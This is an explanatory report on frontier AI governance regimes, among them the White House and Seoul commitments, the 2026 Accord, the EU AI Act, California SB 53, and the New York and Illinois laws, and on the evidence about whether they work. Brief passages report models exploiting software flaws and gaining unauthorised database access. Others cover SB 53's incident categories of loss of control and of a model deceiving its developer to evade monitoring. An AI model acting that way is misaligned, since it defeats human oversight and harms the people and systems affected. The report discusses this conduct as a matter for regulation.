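# The effectiveness of AI governance frameworks: regulatory designs tried for frontier AI and the evidence on their results

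## What governance frameworks for frontier AI are and how their effect can be judged

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, these are the largest models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Rules for these models mostly address a few severe risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. A governance regime is any set of rules or collective commitments, binding or voluntary, meant to direct how developers build and release AI.

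Most of the regimes tried so far rely on a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. For instance, a developer might commit to withholding a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until filters reliably block such requests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine regimes and proposals, six of them bills in American states. All nine include four measures: writing a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. They differ on which developers must take these measures, which models and risks are covered, and who checks compliance.

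Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the total number of operations used to adjust a model's numerical parameters during training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and totals are written as powers of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days, and about 116 days to reach 10^26, the American threshold, which goes back to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, says that a developer that crosses either threshold will spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability, and the AI Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, call it "one of the relevant approximations". Compute is attractive as a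 measure because a developer can know it in advance. When the state reviews California's threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### From promises to statutes

Governments first obtained promises from AI companies. The Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies in July 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a wider group from several countries agreed to the pledges that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). CSIS counts 20 signatories. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop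 or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

Statutes followed in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds further duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains as risk of large-scale harm. The Act applies in stages, as the Commission notes in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Providers may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties, but it does not replace the law or excuse anyone from it, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The California Legislature's disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to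 publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments and to report the most serious incidents to the state. It leaves the choice of safety measures to the developers.

| Date | Regime | Legal status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Voluntary | Seven American companies make promises on testing and security |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Companies from several countries promise to publish safety frameworks |
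| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding | The Act enters into force; its duties on general-purpose models apply a year later, from 2 August 2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty | The EU publishes the Code |
| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | Binding | The governor signs the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement | Binding | The Commission gains power to investigate and fine model providers |

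As of early December 2026, the evidence on binding rules comes from sixteen months of European duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce for the last four, and eleven months of SB 53. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists two more state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but neither takes effect before 1 January 2027.

The regimes also differ in how they can change. A fixed rule is a requirement or limit written into a statute, which only new legislation can change. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is a fixed rule because the California Department of Technology must review it every year but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Adaptive regulation consists of rules designed to be revised as evidence arrives, through reviews, delegated powers, codes or developer-written plans. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is adaptive because *Article 51* requires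 the European Commission itself to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary.

### Four levels of evidence

People who say that a governance regime works may be judging the text of its rules, what developers publish, what developers do, or whether harm falls. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. An evaluator could examine what the law requires, whether a developer posts the description, whether its engineers restrict access as described, or whether thieves succeed less often.

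Much comparative research examines only the text of rules, which is public and easy to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records provisions word for word and codes who bears the obligation, whether an evaluator must be independent of the company it evaluates, and whether a provision is absent or the researchers have not looked for it yet. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar instrument for national policies and adds questions on whether a government could implement them. This work is necessary, since nobody can test compliance with a rule before establishing what it requires, but it does not show whether companies comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these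 models, wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of training content, a duty that had applied under the AI Act for a year. Some of the gaps may have been lawful, because models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period, and a request for information, as Arab 48 notes, does not establish a breach. Even so, considerably fewer summaries had been published than the statute alone would suggest.

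Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of a company's conduct, because the framework is the company's account of itself. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a synthesis of half a decade of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the documents and review bodies that satisfy a regulator while its practice and the resulting risks stay much the same. This pattern is well documented in other fields of regulation. Some laws narrow the gap between documents and practice. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about that compliance, and METR puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. A framework published under SB 53 is therefore better evidence than the same words published under the Seoul commitments. But someone still has to discover the violation,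 and SB 53 requires no outside audit and permits redactions for trade secrets and security. European campaigners similarly object, in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. A lack of publication doesn't establish poor conduct either, since a company can guard its weights well and publish nothing about it.

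A developer's conduct is also weak evidence about harm, because the measures it promised may not work. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but on METR's reading the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Harm also depends on people the regime does not cover, such as criminals who improve their methods and developers whose models fall below the threshold.

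In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature gave the law's aim as more transparency and acknowledged that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 could therefore achieve its aim without any measurable fall in harm. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this aim by citing what they call an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. On this view, a law that produces information about AI risks is worth having because it makes better policy possible later. The argument is reasonable, and it provides a separate test for disclosure laws: whether officials learned something they would not otherwise have known and then used it.

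### What would have happened anyway

Even good evidence of what developers do does not show why they do it. Judging a rule's effect requires comparing their behaviour with the counterfactual, which is what they would have done without the rule. Suppose seven of ten developers publish a safety framework before any law requires it, and nine do after a law takes effect. An official report could truthfully give the compliance rate as 90 per cent. But seven developers were already publishing, so an observer can credit the law with at most two, and with fewer if one of those two had planned to publish anyway because a large customer wanted it.

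The ceiling of two on the law's effect assumes that the original seven would have kept their frameworks without it. If competition would have pushed three of them to drop their frameworks, the law also kept those three frameworks in place, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. A law's effect may therefore be smaller than the compliance rate suggests but larger than the change in that rate.

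In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but it complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The number of published frameworks is therefore a poor measure of the law's effect. Any effect should appear among the companies that lagged, in more detailed and consistent reports, or in companies keeping promises they would otherwise have withdrawn.

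In other fields, economists estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing regulated firms with similar firms that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier AI has almost no such comparison group because so few firms have the money and computing power to develop it. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models, from two developers, had used more than 10^26 operations of training compute, and around fifteen more had used between 10^25 and 10^26. These outside estimates may miss some models, but the rough scale matters more than the exact count. In a group of ten companies, one company changing its decision moves any percentage by ten points.

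The same companies also came under several regimes at nearly the same time, so observers could not study the effect of any one regime alone. A developer that rewrote its framework in January 2026 might have been responding to SB 53, which had just taken effect, to the European duties that had taken effect five months earlier, or to its own Seoul commitment.

Developers also helped to write the rules. CSIS says the regimes are similar because largely the same companies, academics and civil society groups advised on all of them, and because the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Companies will mostly comply with a rule that copies existing practice, but the rule will change little. Conversely, a before-and-after comparison can understate a law's effect, because a company that expects the law may adopt its requirements early, and the comparison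 will then count that change as voluntary. Assessors with no connection to developers or regulators are also scarce. According to the author list of *Trust but Verify*, its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves do not discredit the work, but readers should know about them.

The worst harms are too rare for their frequency to show whether a law works. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose the chance of such an event were 5 per cent a year without a law and half that with one. The probability of five years without a catastrophe would then be 77 per cent without the law and 88 per cent with it. Five such years would be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked,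 even though halving the risk would be a very large achievement. Lesser incidents are more frequent and so more informative, but a duty to report them raises the number officials know about even while the true number falls, and California exempts the reports from its public records law.

This evidence is thin, and people hold five positions on how to govern frontier AI. Some think developers should bind themselves to their own rules. Others think the law should require disclosure and independent audits. A third group wants fixed duties paired with a code that can be updated, as in the EU. A fourth wants governments to test models or grant permission before release, and a fifth thinks the burdens of frontier rules outweigh their benefits. These groups disagree on four questions of fact: whether developers keep commitments that nobody enforces, whether binding rules have changed what developers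 do, how the rules performed in the agent incidents of 2026, and whether fixed limits or updatable rules have kept pace with the technology.

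## The case for letting developers bind themselves

Supporters of self-governance think that the companies building frontier models should also write the rules for building them, at least while the science of testing is young. Their main reason is that a developer's engineers know what data went into a model, how it behaved in internal tests and which safeguards failed, and much of this information never leaves the company. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that a law prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date.

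A company can also revise its own document in weeks if its management agrees, whereas California's compute threshold changes only when the Legislature passes a new law. If a legislature in 2023 had made a particular multiple-choice biology exam the legal test for dangerous models, companies would still have had to run it after most models scored near the top and it no longer distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones.

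Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who criticise voluntary schemes in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, acknowledge that such schemes let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and work the same way in countries with different legal systems. The point about legal risk matters because a company that expects a fine for every shortfall it documents has a reason to test less and write less down.

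Some supporters see companies' voluntary promises as a bridge to law, and others see them as a substitute for it. The Biden administration took the first view. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the promises as steps companies could take while the government worked on regulation. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also predicts that binding rules will take time and says the promises provide some accountability meanwhile. The Trump administration is closer to the second view. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The first view is easier to defend because the promises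 only have to be better than nothing for a few years, whereas a substitute for law has to hold indefinitely, even when keeping the promises becomes expensive.

### What companies promised in 2023, 2024 and 2026

The 2023 commitments start from a broad principle. White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) makes each company responsible for establishing that a product is safe before releasing it. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

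- to have internal and outside testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to research the risks AI poses to society
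- to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection

Wang and colleagues explain that the July text of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A signatory's new model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, which extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier.

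No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The wording was also loose. One passage commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that commitment. Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly to show whether the promises changed their behaviour. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration, which had obtained them, even though President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Supporters can count that in favour of voluntary schemes, although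 a scheme with no monitoring body also leaves a new government little to dismantle.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to a rule. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, assess risks at every stage of a model's life, and keep investing in their ability to test, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government drew attention to the range of countries represented, which included China (Zhipu.ai) and the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute). A treaty or a set of matching national laws with that reach would have taken years.

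The Seoul pledge to hold back a model whose risks are too high is stronger than anything in the 2023 text, because it requires the company to give something up in certain circumstances. But each company sets its own risk threshold and judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. A company with a very high threshold could sign in good faith and never come close to having to hold back a model.

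On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that other executives, including Microsoft's chief executive, attended without signing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of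 the board receives both sets of reports.

The Accord borrows this structure from corporate finance, where management also designs the controls and others test them. It has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq points out that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Its four layers also don't include a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, which the Seoul text at least required companies to define. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

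The Accord also does not specify who may act as auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm could, for instance, help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the Accord's text clearly has the gap she describes.

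Little has happened under the Accord so far. On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. As of early December none of these deadlines had arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them. Meeting some of them may also change little. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that many developers already have internal safety teams.

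### Inside a company safety framework

Each company's own safety framework is supposed to provide the detail missing from these joint texts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and finds nine recurring parts, though only half of the frameworks have all nine.

| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
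|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
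| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it revises the document | 12 |

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reviewed tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each domain, OpenAI describes how a model's abilities could lead to a specific severe harm (a threat model) and sets matching thresholds.

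In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each new model with the previous year's models, each might add too little to reach the threshold even when their combined help was enough to pass it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

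OpenAI then tests whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which METR calls elicitation. One method is an uplift trial, which examines how much access to a model helps novices with a task. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI reported that, before it added safeguards, its deep research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is roughly the High threshold.

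If a model tests at High, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and robust safeguards before release. If it tests at Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This makes sense for a model that could do serious damage if someone stole it or if it acted on its own inside the company.

OpenAI makes the judgements at each of these stages. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and the company promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a standard it does not define numerically. Other companies' thresholds are similarly worded. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared refers to "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the help in the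 same uplift trial was significant. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its own framework as allowing flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are easier to check but, like the biology exam, may measure the wrong thing.

All twelve companies also say they will revise their documents, and several have done so more than once. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's was at version 3.0 and Anthropic's at version 2.2. In California, SB 53 makes published frameworks binding on large developers, leaving only the choice of thresholds and safeguards voluntary.

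### Why a promise might hold without a penalty

A company acting only in its own interest will keep an unenforced promise when the gain from breaking it is less than the loss if outsiders find out, multiplied by the probability that they do. Suppose keeping a promise means delaying a release, which would cost the company $200 million, while being caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost business. The company will then keep the promise as long as the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent.

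Much of L would come from reputation and customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Accord was basically meant to give the American people and the companies' customers confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). A hospital or bank choosing between similar models may well prefer the supplier with a credible safety record. This pressure is strongest for risks that fall on the customer. A bank has good commercial reason to care whether an AI agent leaks its data, but much less to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

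Staff are better placed than customers to notice a broken promise. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival, and a written threshold gives them a specific commitment to cite when management wants to release a model early. But they may also own shares that gain value from a successful launch, so their interests can conflict.

If a company publicly says it tests for a danger and doesn't, courts and regulators may act later, and plaintiffs can use the written commitment against it. Crowell & Moring says private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But the threat of liability also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague. That weakens one of the arguments for voluntary rules, that companies could experiment without writing every sentence to minimise legal risk.

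All these pressures depend on someone finding out, and the voluntary schemes do little to make that more likely. The Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so customers would learn of a bad finding only if the company or an insider told them.

The standard objection is that competition weakens promises by raising G. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model, so that waiting would cost the company $600 million instead of $200 million. The promise would then hold only if the chance of exposure were above 60 per cent. Each company might prefer that all of them wait, but still release early for fear of being the only one to wait.

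Joint pledges are the supporters' best answer, because a company loses less by delaying when its competitors delay too. They work only if the important competitors sign and believe each other, and the Accord has no signatory from outside the United States. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies face less legal risk when a statute requires them to slow down than when they agree among themselves to do so.

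Developers can amend their own frameworks in weeks, which is central to the case for self-governance but also worries critics. A company can use this freedom to replace a bad test with a better one, or to relax a threshold that its next model is about to cross. It can give a reasonable explanation for either change, and outsiders who cannot see the test results will have trouble telling whether the framework was improved or weakened.

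## The case for disclosure laws and independent audits

Disclosure laws give outsiders some of the information they need to judge such changes. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Supporters of these laws agree with advocates of self-governance that developers know most about their own models and should choose the safety measures, but they want the law to make developers disclose those choices and keep to them.

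California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a working group on frontier AI after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), describes its principles as "trust but verify". In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The Carnegie report is a guide for officials who implement such laws, so it is more an argument for the approach than an independent test of it. Its contributors' later moves to AI companies and the state are a separate reason to question its independence.

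A hypothetical example shows when it is worth gathering evidence before regulating. Suppose a safeguard would cost developers $2 billion a year, and legislators think there is a one-in-four chance that it would prevent $6 billion of harm a year and otherwise none. Its expected benefit is $1.5 billion a year, so they reasonably reject it and accept an expected loss of that amount. Now suppose a disclosure law costing $100 million could first establish whether the danger is real. Legislators would then impose the safeguard only in the one case in four where it is needed, and the expected cost, including the disclosure law, would fall to $600 million.

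The saving disappears if the disclosures are misleading, or if legislators learn of the danger and do nothing. It also shrinks with every year it takes to gather the evidence. Singer and colleagues say that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker than it was when California passed SB 53, unless the law is already producing useful information.

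### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies most of the paperwork, but a new company with billions in investment and few sales could also avoid the heavier duties while training a very capable model.

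Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller companies need to provide only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe any other steps they took under their frameworks. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

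The framework must describe how a large developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 does not set how low the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, developers need only explain whether and how they manage these risks. They must, however, comply with whatever they write. A company can therefore be fined for skipping a specific test it promised to run before every release, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing.

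Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model on its own systems for months before releasing it. The Assembly committee notes that an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final Act gives the Office no power to inspect a developer or demand the test results behind the summaries.

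Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the Act limits to four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

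Only the last of these incidents can happen without anyone being harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. According to the Assembly committee, the bill's sponsors addressed opponents' concerns in part by narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This concession seriously weakened a law meant to generate evidence, because near misses are more common than disasters and officials can learn from them before anyone dies.

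Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few developers are covered, the Office may have trouble including much detail without revealing which company was involved.

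The state can also learn about risks from employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

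METR adds that general labour law protects every California-based employee who reports a breach of SB 53. But the bill's sponsors dropped contractors from the protections in SB 53 itself. This leaves a gap when developers hire outside testers, who may be the first to see a dangerous result.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The fine alone would rarely give a company enough reason to delay a release. A public finding that a company misled people about catastrophic risk could hurt it much more by driving away customers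 and staff, although the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Supporters can reply that the law passed only because it was narrow. An earlier version passed the California Senate 37 to 0. Anthropic backed the bill, but several business groups opposed it or wanted further changes even after the cuts. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required much more. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, also defends the limited scope, but says the law's value will depend on how well the state carries it out and whether it keeps its definition of the frontier current.

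### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, and its statement of purpose repeats California's sentence about developers taking due care (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, identifies two important differences: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step further.

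| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |
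| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Large developers | Large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The New York penalties are as listed by the bill tracker BillTrack50, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties and dates. CSIS identifies RAISE as the state law without whistleblower protections. METR says New York's frameworks must be more detailed than California's, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical ones. The new office's rulemaking could matter more than this disagreement.

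The difference between the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines also depends on when the clock starts. California's starts when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until it finishes its internal investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official text that predates the signing, leaves less room for delay because it starts the clock once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer operating in all three states will probably build one reporting process around the 72-hour deadline, in which case California would benefit from the other states' stricter rule. But Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident, so Illinois officials will hear sooner about the same narrow set of events.

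Registration is a small duty with some practical value. Large developers in New York and Illinois must file a disclosure statement and help pay to administer the law, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed. New York fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. California's SB 53 provides no such list, so Californians must work out for themselves which companies are in the upper tier.

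### Why supporters want outside auditors

All three states rely on the developer to describe its own conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that "Transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this passage against SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group argues that without outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

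A developer's public disclosures can be accurate and still hide a gap in its testing. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether its models help novices make a pathogen. The company tests an early version, then releases a much more capable one without repeating the test. Its published summary might truthfully report that the test took place. The Attorney General could discover the problem only if an employee came forward or an incident exposed it. An auditor with access to the unredacted records could find it quickly by comparing dates and version numbers.

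Legislators in both California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation and then dropped the idea. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally required it, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California legislators added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, which the Assembly committee describes as independent audits from 2030, and later removed it. On outside evaluation, both states now require large developers only to disclose how far evaluators were involved, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none.

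From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to make public both a summary and the full text with any redactions. The state also receives the redacted version.

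This audit checks procedure, so it would catch the trial that was run on the wrong version, but not a framework whose threshold was set too high. An outside evaluator who tests the model directly might find a danger that the company missed, but no American state law requires such testing. Procedural audits are still useful when they find nothing, because a company that expects someone to read its test logs has a reason to keep proper logs and to write only promises it can carry out.

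Audits also help careful companies prove that they are careful. If customers cannot tell an accurate safety claim from an inflated one, the company that spent more on safety gains little from saying so. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) describes it as very unusual that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, and this benefit could explain part of their support. The companies may also have backed the law because they expect a procedural audit to change little, or because one manageable state law might discourage harsher ones.

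### Who would do the auditing

Malackowski and Malackowski object that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The statute requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Financial auditing has long-established standards, as well as examinations and professional bodies that can discipline members, but auditing of AI safety frameworks has no comparable tradition. An accounting firm could meet the expertise requirement by hiring a few specialists, but two firms might still disagree about what counts as substantial compliance with a loosely worded framework.

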